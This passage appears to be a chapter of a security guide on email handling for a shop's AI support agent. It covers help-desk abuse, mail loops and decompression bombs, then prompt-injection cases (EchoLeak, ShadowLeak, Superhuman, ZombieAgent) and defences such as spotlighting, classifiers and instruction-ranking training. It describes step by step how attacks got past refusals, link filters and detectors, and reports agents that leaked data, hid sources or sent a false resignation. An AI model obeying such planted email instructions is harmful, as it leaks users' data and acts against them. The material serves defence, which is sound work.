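A help desk can also give outsiders a way to receive mail at a company's domain. In September 2017, the Belgian researcher Inti De Ceukelaire published an attack based on this, which he called the Ticket Trick. Many companies let anyone with an address at their domain join their workspace on Slack, a messaging service. Slack emailed a confirmation link to the address, assuming that only an employee could read mail sent there.

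GitLab, which hosts software projects, gave its users gitlab.com addresses for adding issues to their own projects by email. De Ceukelaire signed up for GitLab's Slack workspace with one of these addresses. The confirmation link appeared in his project's issue list, and he used it to join the company's internal channels, according to SecurityWeek's *Internal Communications of Many Firms Exposed by Helpdesk Flaws*.

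De Ceukelaire used another version on Vimeo, a video service whose customers could read their support tickets on a website. He gained access to the support site as feedback@slack.com, the address from which Slack sent its confirmations, and could then read the confirmation that Slack had sent to Vimeo's support address. According to The Next Web's *This hacker gained access to hundreds of companies through their helpdesk* (2017), half of the help desks he examined had the same basic flaw of not properly verifying a user's email address. He found no sign that anyone had used the attack before him.

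GitLab made its Slack workspace invite-only. Slack added a random string to the address it sends confirmations from, so an attacker could no longer register that address with a help desk in advance. But Slack later let people log in with Apple accounts, and Apple sent its verification codes from a fixed address. In 2024, Daniel created Apple accounts under companies' support addresses and used the Zendesk flaw to read the tickets that contained the codes. He reports that this worked for hundreds of companies.

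GitLab's *Incoming email* now advises administrators to receive such mail on a subdomain, such as incoming.hooli.com, or on a separate domain. This works only if no other service accepts every address under the main domain as proof of employment. The shop's customers already write to support@shop.example, so making its staff services invite-only would be easier. The shop should also keep verification codes and password-reset links out of any ticket that a customer can read, and use a different mailbox for its own accounts with other companies.

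### Automatic replies and mail loops

Suppose the shop's help desk and a supplier's both automatically acknowledge every email. The shop's acknowledgement opens a ticket at the supplier, whose acknowledgement opens one at the shop, and the exchange continues until something stops it. If each reply takes a minute, they exchange 1,440 emails a day. The number grows much faster if each reply goes to several addresses that also answer automatically. If every message gets two replies, the tenth round alone has 1,024 emails.

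*Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004) sets out the standard ways to prevent this. A program must not blindly answer every message, and each automatic reply should normally go to only one recipient. Programs should mark their replies with `Auto-Submitted: auto-replied`, and shouldn't answer any message in which that field has a value other than "no". They must never reply to a message with an empty return address, such as a bounce. For notices such as "out of the office", Moore recommends sending the same reply to the same person at most once every seven days.

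GitLab follows part of this advice by ignoring messages marked as automatic. But an old program may not add the field that marks them, and an attacker will leave it out, so the shop also needs to limit automatic replies to each address. Five a day would stop a loop without affecting many people, while one a week would be too few for a customer with several orders.

An attacker can also direct automatic replies at somebody else. GitLab warns that if it rejects an unwanted message with a forged sender address, the rejection notice goes to the real owner of that address. Enough of these notices can get the mail server put on a block list. Moore advises email-based services not to send replies of more than a few kilobytes unless they know the owner of the address authorised the request.

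In October 2025, the security journalist Brian Krebs received thousands of emails within a few hours from companies including Discord and The Washington Post. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reports that someone had submitted support requests in his name to hundreds of Zendesk customers that accepted anonymous requests. Each help desk sent him an acknowledgement with a subject line the attacker had chosen. Some of these subject lines contained insults, and others warned of an invented police investigation.

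Zendesk already had rate limits, but they didn't stop the flood. The company described the attack as "many-against-one". If each of 500 companies sends only ten acknowledgements, no single company's traffic looks unusual, but the victim gets 5,000 emails. Only Zendesk could see the total for one recipient, so an effective limit has to apply across all its customers. An individual company can make the attack less useful for harassment by leaving the sender's subject line out of the acknowledgement.

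Companies could also acknowledge only messages that pass DMARC. Spam Resource (2025) explains why help desk services find this difficult to enforce. Many companies receive support mail in an ordinary mailbox and forward it automatically to the help desk. Forwarding breaks SPF and sometimes DKIM, so a genuine customer's message may fail the help desk's check. The mailbox's own server is better placed to run the check. The help desk could use that server's result if it trusts the server and can tell its Authentication-Results field from a forged one.

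### Nested messages and compressed files

A small email can also take a lot of work to process. ZIP files commonly use DEFLATE compression, which can shrink very repetitive data about a thousandfold. A 10 MB attachment could therefore expand to about 10 GB and fill the server's disk. Putting archives inside archives multiplies the effect. If each archive contains ten more, there are 100,000 files at the fifth level.

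MIME parts can be nested in the same way, since a multipart section can contain another multipart section. Each new level takes fewer than 100 bytes, so a 10 MB message can hold more than 100,000 levels. Many parsers use a function that calls itself for each level, and each call uses a little more memory. With enough levels, the parser runs out of memory for these calls and crashes.

The standard defence is to set limits, which Chen's proposal for scanning MIME also requires. The right values depend on the mail that an organisation normally receives. The shop, which gets mostly short messages and photographs of broken kettles, might start with these:

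| Resource | Limit |
|---|---|
| Size of the raw message | 25 MB |
| Levels of nested MIME parts | 10 |
| Number of MIME parts | 100 |
| Levels of nested archives | 2 |
| Total size after decompression | 200 MB |
| Processing time | 30 seconds |
| Memory for the parser | 512 MB |

The program has to count the decompressed bytes as it produces them and stop at the 200 MB limit. It can't rely on the size stated in the archive, because the sender wrote that number. The limit should apply to the entire message, because a separate limit for each attachment would let an attacker multiply the total by adding attachments.

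Limits on individual messages don't protect against a large number of messages. If an attacker sends 600 emails that each take the full 30 seconds, a program that handles one at a time will be busy for five hours. The shop can limit how many messages it accepts from one IP address and process expensive attachments in a separate queue, so that ordinary requests don't wait behind them.

A message that exceeds a limit should go to quarantine, because delivering it unscanned would let attackers easily bypass the virus filter. If the program marks a message as handled only after parsing it, a message that crashes the parser will still be first in line after a restart and will crash it again. The shop can prevent this by recording each attempt before parsing starts and sending the message to a clerk after the second failure. The clerk should get a notice with the sender and subject, encoded for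 display, and not a preview that runs the same parser again.

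## How can the text of an email take over an AI agent?

Zimbra's developers fixed their flaw by keeping the sender's text away from the shell. The developer of a mail agent has no equivalent fix, because a language model has to interpret an email to be useful and can't reliably separate the sentences it should act on from those it should only read.

### One context for every author

Each time the shop's agent has to decide what to do next, its program assembles a text called the context and gives it to the model. For the refund request, the context might contain these parts:

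| Text | Author |
|---|---|
| System prompt, with the agent's job, the refund rules and a description of each tool | The shop's developer |
| Task, such as "Handle the new message in the support mailbox" | The shop's program |
| Sender, subject and body of the message | Whoever sent it |
| Result of the order lookup | The shop's database, but the customer typed the delivery note |
| Earlier messages in the ticket | Staff, the customer, and anyone the customer quoted |

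The model processes all of this as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next, which might be a sentence of a reply or a call to the refund tool. After a tool call, the program adds the result to the context and runs the model again. The email stays in the context, so a sentence in it can influence a refund several steps later.

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that models can't reliably determine the importance of an instruction by where it came from. Developers can label the parts of the context, and AI companies train models to prioritize the developer's instructions over anything in an email. These measures make attacks harder, but the model has only learned a tendency to follow the labels, and no separate mechanism enforces them.

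### Why the remedy for SQL injection doesn't work

SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. In SQL injection, a database treats an attacker's text as part of a command, which parameterised queries prevent. The shop's program might use this one to look up the order number from a subject line:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE number = ?
```

The program sends the value 4417 separately from the command, so the database only looks for an order with that number, whatever the sender puts in the subject line.

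A language model does not separate instructions from data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that a model only ever predicts the next token, whether the text before it is an instruction or data. David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. Willison chose the name "prompt injection" because both attacks exploit the mixing of trusted and untrusted text. David C agrees about the cause but objects that the name leads developers to expect a fix as complete as the one for SQL injection.

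Escaping special characters doesn't help either, because a hostile email can be written in ordinary sentences that contain none. Any change that made those sentences unreadable to the model would also make an honest complaint unreadable.

The shop also cannot tell its agent to ignore every request in an email, because the agent's job is to handle requests from outsiders, such as "Please refund order 4417." The email has to influence the agent in some ways but not in others, and no rule about characters or punctuation can distinguish them.

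David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who has fewer. Developers can usually repair a confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to work out the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. At the shop, an attacker could look up and refund any order, and write to anyone in the shop's name.

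### Rival orders and false facts

An attacker can write an email that tells the model to drop its task and do something else, such as refund a different order or forward other customers' messages. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains that early attacks could be as simple as adding direct instructions to a Wikipedia article, and that models often followed them. Newer models are less vulnerable to such attacks.

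An attacker can also give the agent false facts that seem to justify a harmful action. Suppose the shop's rules require the agent to repeat any refund that failed. A stranger writes that the refund for order 4417 never arrived because the bank had closed the account, and gives a new account number. The email contains no instructions for an AI, but if the agent accepts the story, it correctly applies the shop's rules and pays the stranger.

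A filter can look for a rival order because it addresses a machine and usually asks for something unrelated to the customer's problem. The false story about the refund does neither. A customer whose refund really had failed would write the same words, and nothing in the email shows whether they are true. OpenAI compares recognising such an attack to recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. The shop's payment records would show whether the refund failed, but a filter that reads only the email can't check them.

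Many attacks combine the two approaches by surrounding an order with a story that makes it look routine. OpenAI finds that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the use of pretexts and pressure to manipulate people. It compares the agent to a human support worker who can give refunds and whom some customers will try to deceive.

### Willison's three conditions

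Willison names three capabilities that together allow an attacker to steal data through an agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate with the outside world

A mailbox can combine private data in stored messages, untrusted content from anyone who sends an email, and a way for the agent to communicate by replying or forwarding. Fowler (2026) adds in *Agentic Email* that many websites send password-reset links by email. An attacker could request a reset for somebody's account and then try to get the agent to pass on the link.

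An attack can fail even when these conditions hold, because the model may ignore the attacker's text. The conditions are still useful because a developer can check them by going through the agent's tools, without predicting how a model will respond to a particular email.

An agent can communicate with the outside world in ways that are easy to overlook. Willison includes any tool that can make a web request, even one that only loads an image or shows the user a link. Researchers found a way to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot even though it couldn't send email on its own.

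### EchoLeak

Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security told Microsoft that one email from a stranger could make Copilot leak private data. They named the attack EchoLeak, and Microsoft registered the flaw as CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how it got past each safeguard:

1. The attacker emails an employee. Microsoft has a classifier that looks for prompt injection, but the email reads like a business request to a human recipient, so the classifier lets it through.
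2. The employee later asks Copilot a question. Copilot searches for relevant text and retrieves the attacker's email along with internal documents. Nothing keeps the outsider's text apart from the company's own.
3. Copilot follows the instructions in the email and puts sensitive data into a web address in its answer. Microsoft's filter removes outside links written in the usual form of Markdown, a notation for formatting text, but misses a less common form.
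4. The employee would still have to click the link, so the attacker has Copilot present the address as an image. The employee's browser tries to load the image automatically.
5. A content security policy, which lists the domains from which the page may load images, should block the request. But the list includes a Microsoft Teams domain with a service that fetches any address it receives. The attacker routes the request through that service, and the data arrives at the attacker's server.

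The attacker could get Copilot to retrieve the email by including material on subjects employees often ask about. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* gives staff onboarding and leave of absence as examples. The email also contained a request not to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot's answer didn't list it as a source.

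Security companies call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, though the attack worked only if the employee asked Copilot a question that brought up the email.

Only part of the chain depended on the language model. The link filter and the list of domains failed because the developers hadn't thought of every case, as with FreeScout's list of forbidden file types. Fixing either one would have blocked this route, but the model would still have followed the attacker's instructions.

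Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers didn't have to do anything. It published an advisory on 11 June and said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack against customers. Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The US vulnerability database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

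Only researchers are known to have carried out EchoLeak, so Reddy and Gujral go too far in calling it the first known case in which somebody "weaponized" prompt injection to take data from an AI system in real use. It also had a close predecessor. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a February 2024 attack on the same product, in which a phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024. The user had to click the link in the earlier attack, and EchoLeak's main advance was to remove that step. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, considers EchoLeak an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

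### ShadowLeak and Superhuman

In EchoLeak, the data left through the employee's browser, where a company's security software has some chance of noticing it. In September 2025, the security company Radware described an attack on ChatGPT that avoided the user's computer. It targeted Deep Research, a mode in which ChatGPT spends several minutes reading sources and then writes a report. A user could connect Deep Research to Gmail and also let it browse the web.

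Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an email disguised as a message about a company restructuring. When the user asked for a report on the day's mail, the agent read that email, found an employee's name and address in another one, and opened a URL containing both. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so it did not pass through the company's own web filters. Radware also found no limit on which URLs the agent could open, whereas ChatGPT restricted the domains from which it displayed images.

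The agent refused Radware's first, direct attempts. The researchers then rewrote the email to name the browsing tool, tell the agent to retry after failures and have it encode the personal data, which the email presented as a security measure. They think the encoding worked because the part of the system that made the request received only a meaningless string. Radware reports that the final version succeeded every time, while OpenAI reports a 50% success rate for what appears to be the same email. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

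The email app Superhuman loaded images only from approved domains, but these included docs.google.com, which hosts Google Forms. Anyone can create a form there and write a link that fills in and submits an answer in one step. The researchers made Superhuman's AI put private emails into such a link and present it as an image. When the user's browser tried to load the image, it submitted the form, and the attacker could read the emails in the form's responses.

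PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, published in January 2026, reports that a single answer from Superhuman's AI leaked parts of more than 40 emails. The user had only asked for a summary of recent mail and hadn't opened the attacker's message. PromptArmor hid its instructions in white text but notes that they would have worked in plain view. PromptArmor first reported the problem on Friday, 5 December 2025, and Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features the following Monday.

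A list of approved domains therefore protects data only if outsiders can't receive information through any of those domains. An attacker could get data out of the shop's system without the reply tool if the page where clerks review draft replies loads images, or if the agent can open a tracking link that a customer sends. The shop's developers might miss these routes if they think of the reply tool as the agent's only way to communicate.

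### Harm without exfiltration

An attacker can do damage without extracting any data. A fraudulent refund costs the shop money, and an agent that can delete mail could remove a supplier's warning or a customer's complaint before anyone reads it.

OpenAI trained a language model to invent attacks on the agent in its Atlas browser, letting it try them in a simulator and rewarding the ones that worked. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one attack in which the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent came across a planted email in the inbox, followed the instructions in it, and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI used the attack to train a more resistant version of the agent.

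A false summary can do harm even if the agent has no tools. The security company Forcepoint hid instructions in a test email and gave it to an AI summariser with no special protection. The summary had the wrong dates, left out a lot of information and gave an invoice amount more than five times the real one. Someone who relied on it might pay the wrong sum. At the shop, a clerk who approves refunds from the agent's summaries could likewise refund the wrong amount.

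### Agents that start when a message arrives

Copilot, Deep Research and Superhuman read mail when a user asked them to, so the attacker had to wait for a request. The attacker's email also had to be among the messages the assistant retrieved. In the Superhuman test, the assistant looked only at mail from the last hour.

A user's request also provides a standard for checking the agent's actions. If the user asked for an out-of-office reply, sending a resignation clearly isn't part of the task. This check is less useful when the request is vague, and OpenAI advises users not to ask an agent to review their email and take whatever action is needed.

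The shop's agent starts whenever a message arrives, as AgenticMail's did, so an attacker can choose a time when no clerk is at work. The attacker can also send several versions of an email to see which one succeeds. Radware's researchers needed several rounds of trial and error to make ShadowLeak work. If the shop's agent answers every message, its replies help an attacker refine the email in the same way.

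The shop's program can also make its agent safer by giving the model a fresh context for each message, with only the new email and the order it concerns. An assistant that summarises an inbox has to read the attacker's message together with other people's mail, which is why Superhuman could leak so much. The shop loses this protection if its agent can search the whole mailbox or look up any order.

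### Hostile text in threads and memory

Starting the agent with a fresh context doesn't help if the program puts the attacker's text back into it. Suppose a stranger emails the agent an instruction that conflicts with its task, and the agent ignores it on Monday. A clerk forwards the email to a supplier with a question, and the supplier's reply on Wednesday quotes the whole exchange. The agent reads the instruction again, this time in a message from an honest sender, even if someone has deleted the original email.

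People seldom reread the older messages in a thread, but an agent may read them all every time. Radware's *ZombieAgent* lists footers, disclaimers and the end of a long thread among the places to put hostile instructions.

The agent can also copy an email's text somewhere that doesn't show who sent it. Suppose a stranger emails a false claim that the manager has approved a refund, and the agent includes the claim in its summary of the ticket. The next time the agent opens the ticket, the claim is in the shop's own notes. A program that marks emails as untrusted wouldn't mark the summary.

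Some agents also keep a memory, a set of notes that the program adds to later conversations. SecurityWeek reported that Radware found a malicious email or file could change ChatGPT's long-term memory. ChatGPT would then follow the attacker's rules in later conversations without another email. According to SecurityBrief, the rules could make the agent collect information over a long period and pass the attack on to the user's contacts. If those contacts also use mail agents, the attack could spread from one mailbox to the next. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* reports that OpenAI fixed the flaws on 16 December 2025.

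If an agent keeps notes, a malicious email can take effect long after it arrives. Suppose the shop's agent keeps notes on customers. A stranger could send an email that makes the agent note that Dana Reyes wants her refunds paid into a new account. Months later, Dana writes a genuine email about a broken kettle, and the agent sends her refund to the stranger. A clerk who investigated would find nothing wrong with Dana's email. To trace the attack, the clerk would have to know when the agent made the note and from which message.

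### Attacks on mail agents in autumn 2026

Until recently, most prompt injection found in real email targeted AI security tools rather than AI agents. In *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, Scholten and Filar (2026) wrote in June that almost all the cases they had seen were meant to persuade these tools that a phishing email was harmless. Scholten and Filar work for Sublime Security, which sells email protection.

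Hidden characters in an email don't prove that someone is attacking an agent. Microsoft (2026) searched email for a set of invisible characters that can carry instructions to a model. The search at first matched the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain the same characters. After Microsoft corrected this, it found phishing messages about finance that used the characters to get past ordinary filters.

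In October 2026, the security company Barracuda described a phishing email with a password-protected attachment for the human recipient and hidden instructions for an AI assistant. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the instructions could make the assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent, so that a recipient who had overlooked it would open it. Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden text that made an AI summary include a false task to change a supplier's payment details. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was.

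Sublime Security observed the other campaign on 22 October. The attackers sent financial controllers invoices for about $88,000 that appeared to come from a cybersecurity company. They posed as founders or chief executives of the controllers' own companies, invented earlier messages in the thread and offered a 10% discount that would soon expire (Trent, 2026, *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*). Each email contained invisible text instructing any AI agent to forward the message and its PDF to what looked like the company's accounts-payable address.

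Sublime tested the email on several models. Some did not mention the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some identified the attack and recommended reporting it. Neither Mascellino nor Trent mentions an agent that carried out the attackers' instructions in real use.

Unlike EchoLeak, the forwarding instruction didn't require the agent to find or reveal anything. But an accounts clerk might trust an invoice more if it came from the financial controller's mailbox. If the address really belonged to the company, a rule against the agent emailing outsiders wouldn't have stopped the message from being forwarded.

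## How is mail prepared before a model reads it, and what does that stop?

The refund request has nine header fields, two versions of the text and an attachment, but the agent needs only a small part of this. Before the model reads a message, the shop's program can choose the useful fields, clean the text and mark it as coming from outside.

### Choosing which fields to pass on

Any field the sender wrote can contain hostile text. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 people attacked a simulated email assistant. Some teams put their instructions in the subject line and wrote an ordinary-looking body. A display name or file name could also carry instructions.

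To handle a refund request, the model needs the message's new text, the order number and perhaps the subject. It doesn't need Message-ID, Received or the MIME headers. If the program leaves a field out, nobody can attack the model through that field, however persuasive the text is. No other measure in this section gives such a firm guarantee, but the program can't leave out the body.

Where code can check a value, the program should give the model the result instead of the original text. It can read the shop's own Authentication-Results field and tell the model only that the sender check failed, so the forged "pass" below it never reaches the model. It can also extract the order number from the subject with a rule that accepts only digits, then look up the order.

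### Converting HTML to visible text

The simplest way to convert HTML is to delete the tags, but this leaves hidden text in place, such as the sentence about the blue box in the kettle email.

A better converter drops scripts, comments and any element that the styling hides, for example with `display:none`, a font size of zero or full transparency. Text in the background colour is harder to detect because the background may come from another element or an image. The program can instead display the message in an isolated browser, with scripts and network access turned off, and read a picture of it with character recognition. This is slower, and character recognition can make mistakes, such as misreading an order number. With either method, the developer must still choose which email client to imitate.

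Attachments need the same treatment. *Prompt injection arrives by email* (Sykes, 2026) gives the example of an engineer's report with six-point white text on page four. The text instructs the agent to mark an insurance claim as settled. Software that extracts text from a PDF normally returns white text along with the rest. Sykes founded SwiftCase, which sells workflow software that includes an email agent.

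Removing hidden text makes it harder to attack an agent without a human reviewer noticing. It does less to protect an unattended agent, because the attacker doesn't need to hide the instructions.

### Removing invisible characters and remote content

The program should also remove invisible characters, such as zero-width spaces and those that can spell out instructions to a model. It should allow some exceptions, such as for flag emojis and for Persian, which uses a zero-width character inside words. The program should clean the text before it runs any other check, since FreeScout's developers created a vulnerability by checking the text before cleaning it.

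Language models use special tokens, reserved symbols that mark where each turn of a conversation begins and ends. The top teams in the LLMail-Inject contest often typed these symbols into their emails so that the model would treat the rest of the email as a new request from the user. In the contest's second phase, the organisers removed special tokens from incoming mail. Removing them stops exact copies, but an attacker can still imitate a message from the developer by writing a heading in ordinary words.

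Remote images and linked pages can change after the program has checked the email, and loading them can show the sender that the message was processed. The program can instead replace each image with a note that an image was there, and each link with its visible text and domain. A clerk would then have to open a customer's link to a photograph of a broken kettle.

### Separating new text from quoted history

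Mail clients mark quoted text with signs such as a `>` at the start of each line, or a line with the earlier writer's name and the date. A program can look for these signs and keep only the text before them. The result is only a guess, because the sender can imitate or remove the signs.

If the shop has its own copy of the conversation, the program can replace the quoted text in an email with the stored messages. This would remove a staff approval that a customer had invented. It would also remove a stranger's old instruction quoted in a supplier's reply, if the program leaves the stranger's original message out of the context.

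The program has to keep the answers that some customers write between the quoted lines. It also has to keep the older text in a forwarded complaint, because that text is the reason for forwarding it.

### Labelling each piece with its origin

After these steps, the shop's program might give the model the following text. The order details are invented for the example.

```
From the shop's systems
  Received: 3 December 2026, 09:14 UTC
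  Sender check: failed for reyes.example
  Order 4417: kettle, €45, delivered, no refund issued

From an unverified outside sender
  Name given: Dana Reyes
  Subject: Re: Order 4417
  New text: The kettle arrived broken. Please refund order 4417.
  Attachment: PDF, not opened
```

SwiftCase puts a label around the email body, each quoted message and the text of each attachment. The label around a quoted message includes that message's sender and subject. Whoever pasted in the quotation supplied those details, so the label should present them as that person's claim.

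Most AI providers also let developers give each piece of text a role, such as system, developer, user or tool. The system and developer roles are for instructions from the companies that run the model and the application, and the tool role is for data the agent has fetched. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that training makes models give more weight to text in the privileged roles, so a program that puts an email in one of them gives its sender more influence. The shop should put the email in a tool message, because if the program pastes it into the user's request, the model may treat the customer's words as the shop's.

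### Delimiters and spotlighting

Nylas advises developers to mark where the email begins and ends with a pair of tags, called delimiters, and tell the model never to follow instructions found between them. It concedes that this won't stop a determined attacker. Its sample code uses the same tags every time and inserts the email body unchanged, so a sender could type the closing tag and make the rest of the email appear to be outside the marked area. The program should remove any copy of the tags from the email or use new random tags for each message.

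Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, developed this idea at Microsoft. Spotlighting changes the untrusted text so that the model can recognise it throughout, and adds an instruction that explains the change. They tested three versions:

| Version | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Delimiting | `<<The kettle arrived broken.>>` |
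| Datamarking | `The^kettle^arrived^broken.` |
| Encoding, here with base64 | `VGhlIGtldHRsZSBhcnJpdmVkIGJyb2tlbi4=` |

Hines and colleagues wrote 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to abandon the task and answer with a single keyword. Without spotlighting, the attack worked in roughly half of cases or more when GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents. Delimiters roughly halved the rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. But GPT-3.5 Turbo often misread encoded text, so they recommended encoding only for the most capable models of the time, such as GPT-4.

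"Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting" advises against plain delimiters because an attacker who learned them could copy them. For datamarking, which inserts a marker throughout the text, it suggests using a random marker for each request. A five-character marker drawn from 20 symbols has 3.2 million possible values. The paper also suggests inserting markers at random positions, since marking only the spaces would leave an attack written without spaces unmarked.

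The 2024 results came from simple attacks that weren't designed to get past the defence. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested spotlighting on Google's Gemini 2.0. They used three automated methods to write attacks meant to steal a passport number through a calendar tool. The methods' best attacks succeeded 13% to 75% of the time when they were refined on a model without the defence, and 65% to 82% of the time when they were refined against spotlighting itself.

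Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found an even larger difference. Standard test attacks against spotlighting succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but attacks that a search program had adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. People in a separate contest found 265 successful attacks. A common technique was to present the harmful action as a step the user's task required. A marker doesn't help much against this, because the model may correctly identify the text as part of an email and still treat the action as necessary for the task.

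Spotlighting can also seem to work because the model no longer understands the mail. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that almost no attacks succeeded against Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, when they combined spotlighting with a long context. They suspect the model couldn't process the complicated formatting, so a developer should test whether the agent still answers honest customers correctly.

### Classifiers that look for injection

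An injection classifier is a program that estimates whether a message is an attempt to manipulate a model. The simplest kind searches for known phrases. SwiftCase sorts matches into three levels of confidence. The highest level is for clear attempts to override the agent's instructions, and the lowest is for questions about what the agent isn't allowed to do. Sykes acknowledges that matching phrases this way catches only attacks that somebody has already thought of.

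Other classifiers are small language models trained on examples of attacks and honest text. A developer can also ask a large model to judge each message, which costs more. Some mail providers include a classifier in their service. *Prompt-injection scanning on every inbound*, a help page from the provider Mails.ai, describes a score from 0 to 1 that arrives with each message. The company advises customers to send anything at 0.5 or above to a person, and never to treat a low score as proof that a message is safe. It warns that short, direct requests, such as "Please refund order 4417", can also score 0.5 or more.

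Ordinary email is full of instructions, which makes hostile ones hard to pick out. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran several detectors on the contest emails that had made the assistant call its sending tool. Two versions of a Microsoft text classifier caught 60% and 68% of these emails from the first phase, but 43% and 49% from the second. A large model used as a classifier caught 99.4% from the first phase and 96.5% from the second.

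The judge also raised more false alarms than the text classifier. In a test on 1,000 emails from the former energy company Enron, the judge flagged 5% and the classifier flagged none. When a flag from any one detector was enough to flag a message, the false alarm rate was 10%.

Attackers who can see how a detector responds succeed much more often than these detection rates suggest. Nasr and colleagues gave their search program the scores from four detectors, and its attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. The shop should therefore never tell a sender that a classifier flagged a message or what score it gave.

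A detector may weaken even the attacks that get past it. In the first phase of the contest, about 19% of the emails that the detectors caught made the assistant call the sending tool, compared with 4% of those that got through. Some of the emails that got through weren't real attacks, which explains part of the difference. But Abdelnabi and colleagues also think wording that avoids detection is less likely to control the model.

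### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a large retailer receives 10,000 messages a day, of which five are hostile. Its classifier detects 95% of hostile messages and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. On an average day, it produces these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 4.75 | 0.25 | 5 |
| Honest | 99.95 | 9,895.05 | 9,995 |

The retailer's classifier wrongly flags about 100 legitimate messages a day and catches fewer than five hostile ones, so about one flagged message in 22 is hostile. The classifier is accurate, but legitimate messages are so common that the 1% it wrongly flags far outnumber all the attacks. At two minutes per message, a clerk would need about three and a half hours a day to review the flagged mail, and might start approving messages without reading them carefully. The classifier would still let one hostile message through to the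 agent every four days.

At the judge's 5% false alarm rate on the Enron emails, the retailer would get about 500 false alarms a day. A higher threshold for flagging emails would reduce false alarms but miss more attacks. The 95% detection rate is also optimistic if attackers adapt their messages to the classifier.

The small shop can tolerate more false alarms. If it receives 200 messages a day with the same proportion of attacks, it gets about two false alarms a day and one hostile message every ten days. A clerk can easily answer two extra emails. The program should send flagged messages to the clerk instead of deleting them, since nearly all come from honest customers.

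### Training models to rank instructions

AI companies also train their models to follow some sources of instructions over others. In OpenAI's order, system messages come first, followed by developer messages, user messages and tool messages. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking as a rule that narrows down the acceptable responses. The model starts with all possible responses, *B₀*, and goes through the roles from highest to lowest. *Cᵢ* is the set of responses that role *i* would accept:

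```
Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ   if at least one response remains
Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁        otherwise
```

Suppose the shop's developer forbids refunds above €200 without the manager's approval, and a sender demands €300 immediately. The model can't satisfy both, so it should ignore the sender's demand. But if a sender asks for a copy of the reply to go to a second address, and no higher-ranked instruction forbids it, the ranking does not block the request because there is no conflict to settle. The developer therefore has to state the limits that an email could conflict with.

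A language model learns to imitate the rule from examples rather than calculating these sets. Guo and colleagues at OpenAI gave a model simple tasks that a short program could grade, such as keeping a PIN secret. A second model wrote conflicting messages, tried them on the first model during training, and revised those that failed. The researchers rewarded the first model for obeying the higher-priority instruction. They also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, so that it couldn't succeed by refusing everything.

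GPT-5 Mini resisted 63.8% of attacks by human testers before the training and 88.2% after it. The trained model scored slightly lower on general chat quality and user preference.

Earlier training methods had mixed results. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks that had worked against Gemini 2.0. According to Shi and colleagues, the strongest email attack then succeeded 54% of the time, down from almost 100%, but a similar attack through the calendar still succeeded 95% of the time. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to raise the success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, from 2% to 96%.

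Developers now report much better results. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's August 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed against 0.05% of users' attempts to override higher-priority instructions but 3.77% of attacks hidden in outside content such as email. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the newer model failed against 0.21% of attacks in outside content. OpenAI used its automated attacker, GPT-Red, in both training and testing, so the model may do worse against attackers who use other methods.

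Anthropic's models have improved too. The Decoder reported in August 2026 that attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 of Anthropic's browser test scenarios. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8 and 2.6% against Mythos 5, although Anthropic had earlier described Mythos 5's result on a Gray Swan test as the best yet.

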